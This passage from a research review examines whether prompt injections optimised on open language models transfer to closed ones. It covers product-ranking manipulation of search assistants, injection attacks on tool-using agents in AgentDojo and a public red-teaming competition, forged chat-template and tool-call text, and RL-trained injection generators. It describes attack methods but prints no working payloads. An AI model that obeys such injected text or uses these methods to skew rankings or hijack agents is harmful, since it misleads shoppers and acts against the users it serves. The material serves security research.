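A large Δℓ means the sentence strongly influenced the answer. The squared correlation, r², was computed for each pair of models, once for the log-odds and once for the effects of deleting sentences. It is 1 if one model's values predict the other's perfectly and 0 if they don't help at all.

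Between open and closed models, the median r² was 0.67 for the log-odds and 0.40 for the effects of deleting a sentence. The least similar pairs scored 0.10 and 0.03, respectively. The deletion effects are more relevant to an attacker, who needs to know how the closed model will react to a change in the text. Their median of 0.40 is well above what Chlenski and colleagues got by shuffling the data, but far below the 0.91 or more that random variation between runs would allow. When they deleted single words instead of sentences, the median r² for deletion effects across all pairs of models dropped from 0.45 to 0.17. This suggests that injections optimised with GCG, which swaps individual tokens, may carry over less well.

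These numbers have two limitations. The "closed" group contains two GPT models and one Gemini model, but also three large Llama models that the researchers used through an API even though their weights are public. The closed models also had to return the probabilities of their answers, so Claude and the GPT-5 family were not tested.

Chlenski and colleagues conclude that models often give the same answer for different reasons, but their own robustness checks weaken this contrast. Most of the models answer most questions correctly, so the log-odds form one cluster for true statements and another for false ones, and r² is high simply because both models in a pair sort the questions into the same clusters. Among the true statements alone, the median r² was 0.50 for log-odds and 0.43 for sentence effects; among the false ones, it was 0.41 and 0.43. Agreement about sentence effects is therefore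 still moderate within each group, but agreement about the answers is not much better.

An attacker may be able to use an open model to predict an injection's effect better than the average r² implies, because an injection is meant to be a sentence that dominates the answer. Chlenski and colleagues used the open Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of each passage most influenced GPT-4o. On the third of the questions where Qwen relied most heavily on a single sentence, it identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple count of shared words and 29% for chance. On the remaining questions, Qwen was right 47% of the time. But these were ordinary passages, and a model may respond differently to a sentence that gives it an instruction than to one that answers a question.

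The same researchers also moved prompts between models, which comes closer to a transfer attack. They used an algorithm called GEPA to improve a system prompt separately for each of 11 models, on a task that asks whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then ran each model's prompt on the other ten. The transferred prompts mostly made no difference or lowered accuracy, and the average change was −1.4%. On average, the receiving model gave the same answer as under its ordinary prompt for 90% of the items. A prompt moved from one model to a second could also do better than a prompt moved from the second to the first.

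When Chlenski and colleagues gave two models the same new system prompt, the shifts it caused in one model's answers explained on average only 9% of the variation in the other's. The figure was about the same for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both from OpenAI, even though their log-odds otherwise matched closely (r² of 0.84). Choosing a source model because it usually gives the same answers as the target is therefore unreliable.

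These were all benign system prompts meant to make the model more accurate, whereas an injection is placed in a web page to produce one particular behaviour. An injection could transfer better, because naming a product first requires no ability that the target model might lack. It could also transfer worse, if the target gives less weight to text from a web page than to its system prompt. The experiment shows that gains from prompt optimisation can be specific to one model, but not how often this happens with injections.

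### From a test prompt to a complete product

Suppose the closed model would follow the injection if it stood in the prompt the attacker used for testing. The product still has to put it there. The chance that a query produces a manipulated answer is

P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(intact, if retrieved) × P(obeyed, if retrieved and intact).

An injection can make the page containing it less likely to be retrieved. Many retrieval systems turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for pages whose embeddings point in nearly the same direction as the query's. They usually measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions are identical. If an injection changes a page's embedding too much, the page stops coming up for queries it used to match.

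Pfrommer and colleagues checked this with one open embedding model and found that product pages with an injection added at the front remained much more similar to their originals than to typical other pages. The median similarity between the original and injected versions of a page was 0.93, and almost every pair reached at least 0.8. Pairs of arbitrary pages from their collection had a median similarity of 0.47, and only 1% exceeded 0.71.

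Pfrommer and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, and an injected page could still lose rank. The arbitrary pairs come from 50 product categories, so they include shampoos matched with lawn mowers, while a blender page competes in search results with other blender pages. They also compared the injected page with its former version, not with a shopper's query. A small drop in similarity to the query could push a page below a close rival. Their injections were readable prose that named and praised the product, which should change an embedding less than a string of nonsense tokens would.

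Extraction and splitting come next. In the laboratory part of the study, the researchers used GPT-3.5 Turbo to extract the text about the product from each page, then cut that text to 1,000 characters. They added the injection afterwards, so neither step could remove it. A production system with a similar extraction step might drop the injection because it doesn't describe the product. When Pfrommer and colleagues later tested a Perplexity model that fetched pages itself, they spread 15 copies of the injection through each page to make it more likely that at least one would reach the prompt. They also gave the model the pages' addresses, so it did not have to find them through search.

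An attacker also cannot see the closed assistant's system prompt. Even in that test, Pfrommer and colleagues wrote the system prompt themselves, whereas Perplexity's public search tool has its own. Optimising an injection over many invented prompts may help, but an attacker can check this only by querying the product.

Filters can make the same model respond differently depending on how a text reaches it. Zou and colleagues noticed that Claude's chat interface appeared to screen requests before passing them to the model, while the API didn't. A suffix that worked through the API could therefore fail in the chat interface.

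Invented numbers show how quickly the losses add up. Suppose that a search engine retrieves a tablet maker's page for 30% of the relevant queries, that the injection reaches the prompt intact in 70% of those cases, and that the closed model, under its hidden prompt and with its filters on, then obeys 5% of the time. The result is

0.3 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.0105,

or about 1% of relevant queries. If better optimisation raised the last figure from 5% to 50%, the total would rise to 10.5%. It could never exceed 21%, because in the other 79% of cases the model doesn't see the injection. A study that hands the page directly to the model would report 5% or 50%, and a study that waits for a live search to find it would report 1% or 10.5%, without any disagreement between them.

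The calculation treats the steps as independent. It multiplies their averages, as if the model were equally likely to obey on every query. In practice, the steps affect one another. A page that matches a query well is more likely to be retrieved and may appear earlier in the prompt, where models tend to favour it. Repeating an injection helps it survive splitting but gives a filter more to detect, and may change the page's embedding.

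Another invented case shows how large the error can be. Suppose half the queries are for the kind of tablet the company makes, and half are about tablets in general. For the specific queries, the engine retrieves the page 50% of the time and the model would obey the injection 9% of the time. For the general ones, the figures are 10% and 1%. The averages are still 30% and 5%, and 70% of injections still arrive intact, but the overall success rate is now 1.6%. If the model instead obeyed 1% of the time on the specific queries and 9% on the general ones, the rate would be 0.5%. The share of shoppers who get a manipulated answer can therefore differ threefold even when all three averages are the same.

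## Ranking experiments on closed models

The last of these factors, the chance that a closed model follows an injection that has reached its prompt, is the easiest to measure. Researchers can send the model a ready-made list of products through its API and see where it ranks the promoted one. Three research groups have done this with text optimised on an open model, in each case mainly Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. None of the experiments involved a live search, so the figures don't account for injections that are lost, in whole or in part, before they reach the prompt.

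In their 2024 paper, Kumar and Lakkaraju adapted GCG to product ranking but studied only open models, such as Llama 2. For closed models, they cited Zou and colleagues' jailbreak suffixes, which had transferred to GPT-4. But suffixes that stop a model from refusing and suffixes that raise a product's ranking may not transfer equally well.

### Transfer to GPT-5.1

Xing and colleagues took texts that RAF had generated on Llama-3.1-8B for a catalogue of ten cameras and tested them, unchanged, on three other open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. They put each text at the end of the promoted camera's description and shuffled the cameras randomly for each trial. They did the same with texts from StealthRank. The table gives the promoted camera's mean rank, where 1 is best.

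| Method | Llama-3.1-8B (the source) | Vicuna-7B | Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-7B | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAF | 3.37 | 3.32 | 3.49 | 3.92 | 5.76 |
| StealthRank | 5.20 | 5.26 | 5.78 | 6.71 | 5.95 |

RAF's texts lost little effectiveness when transferred from one small open model to another. On GPT-5.1, the promoted camera ranked just below the middle of the list. Xing and colleagues write that readable injections keep "partial" effectiveness on closed models, but they don't claim that RAF reliably manipulates these models.

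Their own baseline of about 5.5, the midpoint of the list, makes even that doubtful. The baseline is the same whichever cameras the model prefers, provided that each of the ten is promoted in turn and the model always ranks all ten. Against that baseline, RAF's 5.76 is slightly worse than leaving the description alone, and StealthRank's 5.95 is worse still.

Xing and colleagues give no figure for GPT-5.1 without an injection, so the baseline could be higher than 5.5. If the model left three cameras out of each answer, and each of these counted as rank 11, the mean without an injection would be 6.1, and 5.76 would be a small improvement. Chance could also explain differences of this size. If the GPT-5.1 test followed the paper's usual plan of ten trials per product, it had 100 trials. The average of 100 ranks spread evenly from 1 to 10 would have a standard error of about 0.3, which is larger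 than both the gap between 5.76 and 5.5 and the gap between RAF and StealthRank. The experiment therefore doesn't show that either method affected GPT-5.1, though it could easily have missed a small effect.

The result also weakens the idea that readable text transfers because wording natural to one model is natural to others. Text that reads naturally to Llama-3.1-8B presumably reads naturally to GPT-5.1 as well, yet it didn't visibly help there. The text's claims may matter more. RAF generated text saying that one book in the same dataset had won the Pulitzer Prize. Small models may give such a claim more weight than a stronger model does, although Xing and colleagues did not test this.

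GPT-5.1 is also much larger than the four open models, which all have 7 or 8 billion parameters. None of the targets was a large open model, so the table can't show whether the injections failed because of GPT-5.1's size, its training or something else.

### Transfer to GPT-4o, Gemini, Claude and Grok

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, report much larger effects on four closed models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3). They chose 200 products in each of 15 Amazon categories and collected the top ten results of an Amazon search for each product. They gave each list to the models with a shopper's question and an instruction to rank the products by relevance. The promoted product was always last in the list. The paper describes the models as search-enabled, but in this experiment the models ranked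 lists that the researchers supplied.

The CORE method has three versions. The string-based version optimises a 20-token string on Llama-3.1-8B, with a continuous search much like StealthRank's. The reasoning-based version writes an argument for the product, and the review-based version writes a fake customer review. The last two versions use only closed models. A closed model writes a draft, the program adds it to the product's listing and submits the whole list to the target, and the closed model revises the draft if the resulting order is too far from the desired one. In the main experiments, the model that writes the text is also the target.

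The paper's main result is that the promoted product came first in an average of 80.3% of trials "under the best optimization strategy". Only the two versions that query the target come close to that rate, so the figure reflects query-based attacks and is not evidence of transfer from an open model.

The string-based version comes closer to a transfer attack, but it still requires access to the target's answers. Before optimising, Jin and colleagues collect a few of the target's ordinary answers and put them in Llama's prompt as examples, so that Llama imitates the target's content and format. An attacker could do this without ever trying an injection on the target.

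Jin and colleagues also generated injections with four older methods on Llama-3.1-8B and tried them on the closed models. The table shows how often the promoted product came first in the Home & Kitchen category.

| Text added to the last product | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 4 | Grok-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG suffix, from Llama | 32.5% | 31.5% | 33.5% | 30.0% |
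| CORE string, from Llama | 33.0% | 31.0% | 34.0% | 30.5% |
| Tree search, from Llama | 34.0% | 29.5% | 34.5% | 29.5% |
| StealthRank, from Llama | 42.0% | 40.0% | 43.5% | 38.5% |
| RAF, from Llama | 44.0% | 46.0% | 48.5% | 41.0% |
| CORE reasoning, queries the target | 81.0% | 77.5% | 83.5% | 77.0% |
| CORE review, queries the target | 79.0% | 83.5% | 82.0% | 78.5% |

If the reported results are taken at face value, injections optimised on a small open model put the worst-placed product first on leading closed models between 30% and 50% of the time. CORE's string did about as well in other categories, such as tools and toys, with rates between 30% and 37%. The older methods varied more. For electronics, tree search succeeded 21% of the time on Grok-3, while RAF succeeded 52.5% of the time on Claude 4. Success rates also varied with the source model. Strings optimised on Vicuna-13B put the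 product first in 26% to 29.5% of Home & Kitchen trials, and strings from Mistral-7B did so in 21.5% to 26%.

The only baseline in these comparisons is a listing with nothing added, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the optimisation. Twenty random tokens or a sentence of ordinary advertising might also have had some effect. This is a serious gap because the results in the first three Llama rows are nearly identical. A string of gibberish and a paragraph of readable sales copy work in very different ways, yet they raised the product by almost the same amount on models from four companies.

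### How much of the gain comes from starting last

The promoted product was last in the list both with and without the injection, so its position alone can't have caused the gains. But starting last may have inflated them.

Jin and colleagues explain the 0% baseline by saying that the models largely keep the products in the order they receive them. If so, anything that disrupts this order will help the last product, even if it doesn't favour that product. If the injection only made the model rank the ten products at random instead of in Amazon's order, the last product would come first in 10% of trials, reach the top three in 30% and reach the top five in 50%. With CORE's string, the rates on GPT-4o were 33%, 45.5% and 55%. The top-five rate is barely above the random rate, but the first-place rate is more than three times the random rate, so random reordering can't explain the whole effect.

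The three rates imply that the product rose by an average of between 4.3 and 6.3 places, if it would otherwise have stayed in tenth. A random order would have raised it by an average of 4.5 places. A product that started in the middle of the list would have gained nothing on average from a random order, so testing one starting position is not enough to establish how strong an injection is.

It is also unclear whether Jin and colleagues measured the 0%. They write that they "use the original ranking as the baseline". If that means Amazon's ranking, the rate is zero by definition, because they chose the product that Amazon ranked last. The models might sometimes have ranked it higher without any injection.

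The theoretical part of the paper adds to the doubt. It models the chance that the product in position k comes first as

log P(first) = f − λk + c,

where f measures how well the product's text fits the query, λ is the strength of the position bias and c is a constant. As an illustration, Jin and colleagues take λ = 0.3, which gives a product in tenth place a chance of about e⁻³, or 5%, and they treat this as roughly zero. But in a category with 200 products, a 5% chance would put about ten of them first. If the 0% is a measured rate, the bias must be considerably stronger than in their example.

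Another of their experiments shows how much position can matter. They took three products, added a different kind of CORE text to each (a string, reasoning or a review) and tested all six orders. GPT-4o ranked the product with the review first in 73.5% of trials when it was listed first, followed by the product with the string and then the one with the reasoning. When the products with the review and the reasoning swapped places, the rate fell to 26.5%. That 47-point drop is larger than the gain from CORE's string in the main experiment, although part of it comes from moving the reasoning to the top.

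Position wasn't the only factor, however. The product with the string came first in at most 8.5% of trials in any order on any of the four models, and it usually ranked last of the three even when it was listed first. Whatever helped the string in the main experiment had less effect than readable text tuned on the target.

### Fifteen methods under one prompt

In *GEO-BENCH*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of a single starting position by using every item in every list as a target, for a total of 729 targets in 83 lists. Each list had seven to ten items, mostly products but also some news articles, web pages and other texts. They gave the ranking model each list in ten random orders and took the target's median rank. They used the same ten orders before and after adding the text, so a lucky order could not favour either version.

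Their main measure is the normalised rank gain,

NRG = (r_before − r_after) / (L − 1),

where r is the target's median rank and L the number of items in the list. A move from sixth to third place in a list of ten gives 3/9, or 0.33. Unlike the share of the gap closed, which the first section defined, NRG divides by the longest possible climb and not by the room that this particular product had left. Since every item takes its turn as the target, the average starting point is close to the middle of the list. An attack that put every target first would therefore average about 0.5, and only a product that rises from last to first scores 1.

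Nimase and colleagues tested 15 methods. Three use token gradients and need the model's weights: RAF, StealthRank and Kumar and Lakkaraju's GCG. In ten others, GPT-4o-mini rewrites the description once in a given style, such as adding statistics or quotations, without feedback on how any model ranks it. In the remaining two, Llama-3.1-8B writes a persuasive suffix, either in a single attempt or through tree search. In the main test, Llama-3.1-8B was also the ranking model. Nimase and colleagues then gave the finished texts to other models, including one closed model, GPT-4o-mini.

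| Method | What it used | NRG on Llama-3.1-8B | NRG on GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffix (30 targets only) | Llama's weights | 0.013 | −0.002 |
| RAF | Llama's weights | 0.026 | 0.013 |
| StealthRank | Llama's weights | 0.031 | 0.034 |
| Single-attempt suffix | No feedback | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| Six strongest rewriting styles | No feedback | 0.079 to 0.125 | 0.048 to 0.082 |
| Tree search | Llama's rankings | 0.179 | 0.096 |

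The token-gradient methods did worst, even on the model they had optimised against. In a list of ten, StealthRank's gain of 0.031 is a rise of just over a quarter of a place. The best rewriting style, which combined all the others, gained about 1.1 places, and tree search gained about 1.6. Tree search moved 24% of targets into first place, while the token-gradient methods moved at most 10%.

Tree search had an important advantage because it tried its candidates under the same ranking prompt that the final test used, while the token-gradient methods used the prompts that came with their own code. Nimase and colleagues rightly argue that an attacker who has downloaded a model's weights still doesn't know a company's prompt. But because the methods used different prompts, the comparison can't show that gradients are less useful than rankings. Showing that would require running a gradient method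 under the final prompt, which Nimase and colleagues name as the next test.

The difference between tree search and the single attempt is feedback from the ranking model. The amount of computing does not explain the gap. Tree search used an average of 74 rankings from that model per target and about 300 GPU hours in all, compared with about 400 GPU hours for RAF and 430 for StealthRank. Using a better model to write the suffix does not explain the gap either. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the single-attempt suffix, the gain on Llama was 0.042, no higher than when Llama wrote it.

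The GPT-4o-mini column is the most direct evidence here that optimising on an open model can help against a closed one. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the suffixes in both suffix methods, and neither method queried GPT-4o-mini. The single-attempt suffix gained 0.053 on GPT-4o-mini and the tree-search suffix gained 0.096, so the search on Llama added 0.043, or about 0.4 of a place in a list of ten. The confidence interval for a similar comparison on GPT-4o-mini extends about 0.03 either way, so the difference is probably not due to chance.

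This test was easier than a live assistant would be, because GPT-4o-mini ranked the lists under the same prompt that the search had used, so only the model changed. A seller could also have done nearly as well without any search. The best rewriting style gained 0.082 on GPT-4o-mini, and the 95% confidence interval for tree search's lead over it (−0.012 to 0.042) includes zero. However, GPT-4o-mini wrote those rewrites and may favour its own style.

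Results also depended heavily on the products. On a set based on Pfrommer and colleagues' data, tree search gained 0.32 and RAF 0.18, but no method gained more than 0.063 on Kumar and Lakkaraju's three catalogues. RAF's average is 0.026 when each of the five datasets counts equally. It rises to 0.097 when each target counts equally, because more than half the targets come from the one set where RAF works well.

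Nimase and colleagues also scored the texts with a reranker, a smaller model that rates how well each item matches the query without seeing the other items. Search systems often use one to decide which results to pass to the language model. Adding quotations raised the target's ranking on all four language models but lowered it on the reranker, with an NRG of −0.10. StealthRank's suffixes barely changed the target's ranking on the language models but gained 0.115 on the reranker, perhaps because they repeat words for the product. In a product that uses a reranker, an edit that would raise a page's ranking with the language model can therefore make the page less likely to reach that model.

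### The effect of a new prompt

In the main test, GCG, RAF and StealthRank were run on the same model weights they had been optimised on, so a change of model does not explain their poor results. But the prompt changed, because each method had been optimised with its own system prompt and its own wording of the shopper's question. RAF's text had also been optimised to make the model begin a list in a particular data format. All three methods shuffled the products during optimisation, so an unfamiliar product order is an unlikely explanation.

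Nimase and colleagues measured the effect more directly by scoring the same StealthRank texts twice on Llama-3.1-8B, first with StealthRank's own evaluation script and then under their common procedure. The average NRG fell from 0.25 to 0.05. On Kumar and Lakkaraju's catalogues, it fell from 0.43 to 0.03.

StealthRank's script differs from the common procedure in several ways. It wraps the prompt in the role tags of the older Llama 2, and it lays out the products and words the question differently. The common procedure also takes the median over ten orders. Nimase and colleagues didn't vary these one at a time, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of them, and part of it may come from how the two scripts measure success. When they optimised StealthRank with the correct role tags, the gain under the common procedure was even lower, 0.031 instead of 0.051.

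This may explain the conflicting StealthRank results described earlier, where Tang and colleagues reported a mean rank of 1.46 and Xing and colleagues reported mean ranks between 5.20 and 7.34. If targets start at an average rank of 5.5 in a list of ten, an NRG of 0.43 corresponds to a mean rank of about 1.6, and an NRG of 0.03 to about 5.2. So the same texts can give a mean rank close to Tang and colleagues' under one script and close to Xing and colleagues' best under another.

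RAF shows a similar drop. On Llama-3.1-8B, Xing and colleagues reported a mean rank of 3.69 across Kumar and Lakkaraju's three catalogues, or an NRG of about 0.20. Nimase and colleagues measured an NRG of 0.02 on the same catalogues and model, although they generated new texts with slightly different settings. By contrast, when Xing and colleagues moved RAF's camera texts from Llama to Mistral in their own procedure, the mean rank worsened by only 0.12. At least for small open models, changing the prompt may weaken an injection more than changing the model does.

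If the same holds for closed models, the choice of source model is not an attacker's main problem. The owner of a commercial assistant can change its prompt at any time, so an injection tuned to one prompt could stop working even if the model stays the same. None of the three groups tested whether optimising over many prompts helps with product rankings.

### Why the studies disagree

The results differ most for the plain GCG suffix. Jin and colleagues found that suffixes optimised on Llama-3.1-8B put the last product first in 32.5% of trials on GPT-4o, while Nimase and colleagues found that suffixes from the same method and source model had no effect on GPT-4o-mini. The different measures don't explain this disagreement. CORE's string had nearly the same success rates on GPT-4o as the GCG suffix, and it raised the product by at least 4.3 places, or an NRG of at least 0.48. The GCG suffix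 had an NRG of −0.002 on GPT-4o-mini.

Starting position probably explains much of the difference. A product in last place has the most room to rise when the order is disrupted, while Nimase and colleagues' targets started in the middle on average. The last product's text is also closest to the end of the prompt, which might give it extra influence on the answer. One study used full Amazon listings, while the other used short invented descriptions, and Nimase and colleagues had only 30 targets for GCG. GPT-4o-mini is smaller than GPT-4o, but that would be an odd reason for it to be harder to manipulate.

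The studies also rank the methods in opposite orders. In Jin and colleagues' tests, RAF was the best of the transferred methods and tree search was among the weakest, but on GPT-4o-mini tree search gained seven times as much as RAF. Tree search's results may differ because of the prompt. Jin and colleagues ran each older method with the settings from its original paper, so its candidates had probably not been tested with the final prompt, whereas the candidates in Nimase and colleagues' experiment had been. This difference doesn't explain why RAF did so well on four closed models in one study and had no clear effect on GPT-5.1 in another.

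Nimase and colleagues provide the strongest evidence on the size of the effect. They randomised the order, tested every item, reported confidence intervals and compared optimised text with unoptimised text. Their findings also went against their own earlier work, since Xiyang Hu is an author of the RAF and StealthRank papers as well as the benchmark. But they tested only one closed model, and a small one. Jin and colleagues tested four larger models on realistic listings, so their results are a reason not to dismiss transfer. Repeating their experiment with shuffled lists and a handwritten control would show how much of the effect is real.

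In both studies, attackers who could query the target did better. The flaws in the baseline affect all the methods in Jin and colleagues' tests, since each promoted the same kind of last-placed product, but the versions that queried the target still got it to first place about twice as often as the others. Querying may not explain the whole difference, because those versions also had a strong closed model as the writer and could use far more text. The paper's example of the reasoning-based version runs to several paragraphs, while the string has 20 tokens. When Grok-3 replaced GPT-4o as the reviser of the reasoning text aimed at GPT-4o, the first-place rate fell from 81% to 74%, so the reviser doesn't have to be the target, though both models are closed.

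All the tested models were old by October 2026. GPT-4o-mini came out in July 2024, and Jin and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Grok-3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 followed in 2025, and the version of GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025. GPT-5.1 was the newest model and the only one on which transferred injections had no clear effect, but one test with ten cameras can't establish that newer models are safer. The source models were also old and small, with at most 13 billion parameters, so the results don't show what an attacker could do with a large, recent open model.

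## Experiments with tool-using agents

An agent is a language model that can call tools, such as an email account or a banking service, and act on what they return. A search assistant is a simple agent whose main tool is web search. Like other agents, it reads text from strangers while working for a user, so an injection can reach it in the same way. Researchers have also tried agent attacks on newer closed models than those in the ranking experiments.

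Manipulating an agent is usually harder than changing a ranking. The attacker typically needs the model to call a particular tool with the right arguments, for example to send a given message to a given address, and a nearly correct call counts as a failure. The call also has little to do with what the user asked for, whereas a shopper who asks about kettles still gets a list of kettles when the ranking has been manipulated. An agent can also check with its user before acting. Hofer and colleagues found that GPT-5 often asked for more details instead of making the call, which defeated the injection. A search assistant that is only writing a list has less reason to ask. An injection that fails on an agent might therefore still raise a product's ranking in a search assistant that uses the same model.

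### From a small Qwen model to closed models

Hofer and colleagues ran the most direct test of transfer from an open model to closed ones. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office work, banking, travel booking and workplace chat. Each test pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal and puts the injection where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as the body of an email. Afterwards, a program checks the simulated accounts and files to see whether the attacker's action took place. The researchers paired five user tasks with four attacker goals in each setting, for a total of 80 pairs.

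Across all 80 pairs, GCG text optimised on Qwen3-4B for a single pair succeeded against that model in 23.0% of trials. Universal text, which is optimised to work on many pairs, succeeded in 24.1%. To test transfer, the researchers picked 20 pairs where GCG had worked on Qwen3-4B and ran the texts unchanged on seven other models. Each percentage in the table is based on about 480 trials, from four optimisation runs and six trials of each text on each pair.

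| Model | Tailored text | Universal text |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the source) | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

Transfer to the closed models failed almost completely, even though the choice of pairs favoured the attack. The texts did much better on the larger Qwen models, including two nearly 60 times the size of the source model. Universal text also lost less of its success rate in transfer. On Qwen3-32B it kept about three quarters, while tailored text kept two fifths. The owner of a web page would need something like universal text, since they can't know exactly what a user will ask.

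Hofer and colleagues conclude that the main barrier to transfer is the difference in design and training between model families, not size alone. Their test doesn't fully establish this, because every target outside the Qwen family was a closed model. Closed models may resist injections because their developers trained them to, whichever family the injection was optimised on. Testing a large open model from another family would have helped to separate the two explanations.

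GPT-5's robustness clearly explains part of its result. When the researchers ran tree search on GPT-5 itself, tailored injections succeeded in only 4.5% of trials and universal ones in 4.7%. This shows that even direct attacks on GPT-5 rarely worked, though it is not evidence of transfer because the attack was query-based. The universal injections also failed every time on the travel tasks, which were not used in the search. A transferred text that succeeds 1% of the time on GPT-5 should be compared with these figures, not with the 61.3% on Qwen.

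Gemini 2.5 Flash makes a better test because it is easier to manipulate. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) tried AgentDojo's handwritten attack templates on it, and the best one succeeded in 23.6% of 949 tests. The universal GCG text optimised on Qwen succeeded 7.7% of the time. The two studies used different selections of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that optimising on the open model beat a ready-made template. The GCG text may have beaten a bare instruction, which succeeded only 0.5% of the time in Chen and colleagues' tests. But there were only four universal texts, and one that happened to suit Gemini could account for the whole 7.7%.

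The bare instruction may also account for some of the Qwen results. The GCG texts contain the attacker's request in plain English, and a model may follow it without the optimised tokens around it. On Qwen3-4B, Chen and colleagues report a success rate of 11.2% for the request alone. The transfer test had no such baseline, so it doesn't show how much of the 22% to 36% success rate on the larger Qwen models came from the optimisation.

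GCG was a weak method in this setting. The comparisons of GCG variants described earlier come out the same way if a pair counts as broken when any of four attempts succeeds, with random token swaps breaking about 67% of pairs and gradient-guided ones about 50%. In a separate comparison on the office tasks, noise on both sides of the request broke about 35%, noise before it 20%, and noise after it 10%. GCG also succeeded more often when it optimised for a reply agreeing to the request (about 13% of the time) than when it optimised for the exact tool call (about 5%).

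Hofer and colleagues didn't test whether injections found by tree search on Qwen transfer to other models. These injections succeeded almost twice as often as GCG text on Qwen itself, and because they are readable, there is more reason to expect them to transfer. But the results only hint at an answer, which is that they may not transfer well to GPT-5. On Qwen3-4B, injections that claimed authority and told the agent to drop its task often worked at the first attempt. On GPT-5 these mostly failed, and the few successful injections made the attacker's action look like a normal part of the user's task. A search on Qwen is unlikely to find these subtler injections, because cruder ones already work there.

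### A competition with 272,000 attempts

Hofer and colleagues support their conclusion by citing a public competition that produced 95 successful attacks on Qwen, none of which worked on any closed model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, which the security company Gray Swan AI hosted with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, the attack had to trigger a harmful action and keep the agent's final reply from giving it away. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

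The 95 attacks don't give a transfer rate, because the organisers chose to publish attacks that had failed on every closed model, presumably to avoid handing out working ones.

In a larger test, Dziemian and colleagues ran 2,679 of the successful attacks, up to nine for each model and scenario, on all 13 models and two others. Of these attacks, 276 had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model. Those 276 worked 0% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but between 25% and 64% of the time on more vulnerable models. The more vulnerable group presumably includes Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model that was the most vulnerable in the competition. So attacks that work on an open model can also work on a closed one, but how often they do depends heavily on the closed model.

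Transfer worked much better in the other direction. The 44 attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on every other model. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which covers an earlier competition, also reports that attacks on robust models transfer well to less robust ones, and that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses.

This asymmetry puts attackers who rely on open models at a disadvantage, since these models were generally easier to fool than the Claude and GPT models. It also suggests that such attackers should optimise on the most resistant open model available rather than on a small one that takes little compute to run.

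Unlike in an automated transfer attack, people wrote the competition's attacks and could adapt ideas that had worked on one model for use on the next. An attack recorded as an attack on Qwen may therefore have begun on another model, which would make transfer look easier than it is. But attacks often failed when the organisers reran them on the same model they had beaten, so some of the apparent failures to transfer are due to chance. Participants also had advantages that the owner of a web page would lack. They could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, and the organisers had asked providers to switch off their filters.

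### Text that imitates the conversation format

The attacks with the highest success rates in the competition's transfer test imitated the structure of a conversation, using forged tool calls, fake section dividers, or invented messages from the user and the assistant. Each technique succeeded about 30% of the time.

*CounterSteer* (2026) reports a similar pattern. It takes attacks from another public challenge and replays them on two open models that the attackers had not targeted, gpt-oss and Qwen3-30B. Forged conversation turns and tool calls made up 90% to 97% of the successful attacks on the two models. Few attacks transferred overall. In a test with 256 attacks, 7.0% transferred when the prompt included the challenge's own two warnings against injections, and 25.4% transferred when it did not. Both targets were open models, so the result is evidence about what kind of text transfers,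 not about how well closed models resist it.

In *ChatInject*, Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) used such forgeries in an attack. An open model comes with its chat template, which specifies the tags that mark each message's role. Chang and colleagues put these tags around an ordinary injected instruction, so that part of a tool's output looked like a message with more authority. On AgentDojo, this raised the attack's average success rate across six open models from 5.2% to 32.1%. The result fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models can mistake a text's role when it looks like text from another role.

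The transfer test gave each model instructions wrapped in another model's template. The attack succeeded more often when the two templates were more similar. The paper also tests GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose templates are secret, and reports that the attack remains effective on closed models. For attackers who don't know which model they are facing, the paper proposes mixing several templates in one injection.

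ChatInject needs no optimisation and no queries to the target. Chang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write the longer fake dialogues and checked them by hand, but did not tune them against any model's answers. The method uses only the published formatting of open models. It therefore gives an attacker a reason to study open models, but it is not evidence that text optimised on an open model works on a closed one.

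### Generators trained by reinforcement learning

The strongest reports of transfer come from models trained with reinforcement learning to write injections. The model being trained, called the generator, writes an injection, a program tries it on a target, and training makes the generator more likely to write the kinds of text that succeeded. As with tree search, the source is the model whose responses guide the optimisation. In the main experiments this was a closed model, so the results don't show transfer from open to closed models, even though the generator is often a small open model.

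For their method, AutoInject, Chen and colleagues used the open model Qwen2.5-1.5B to write text to add after a plain instruction. Their main experiments were query-based, and AutoInject could try up to 260 versions on the target for each test. It succeeded in 58.0% of tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5% on GPT-5-nano, far more often than the handwritten templates.

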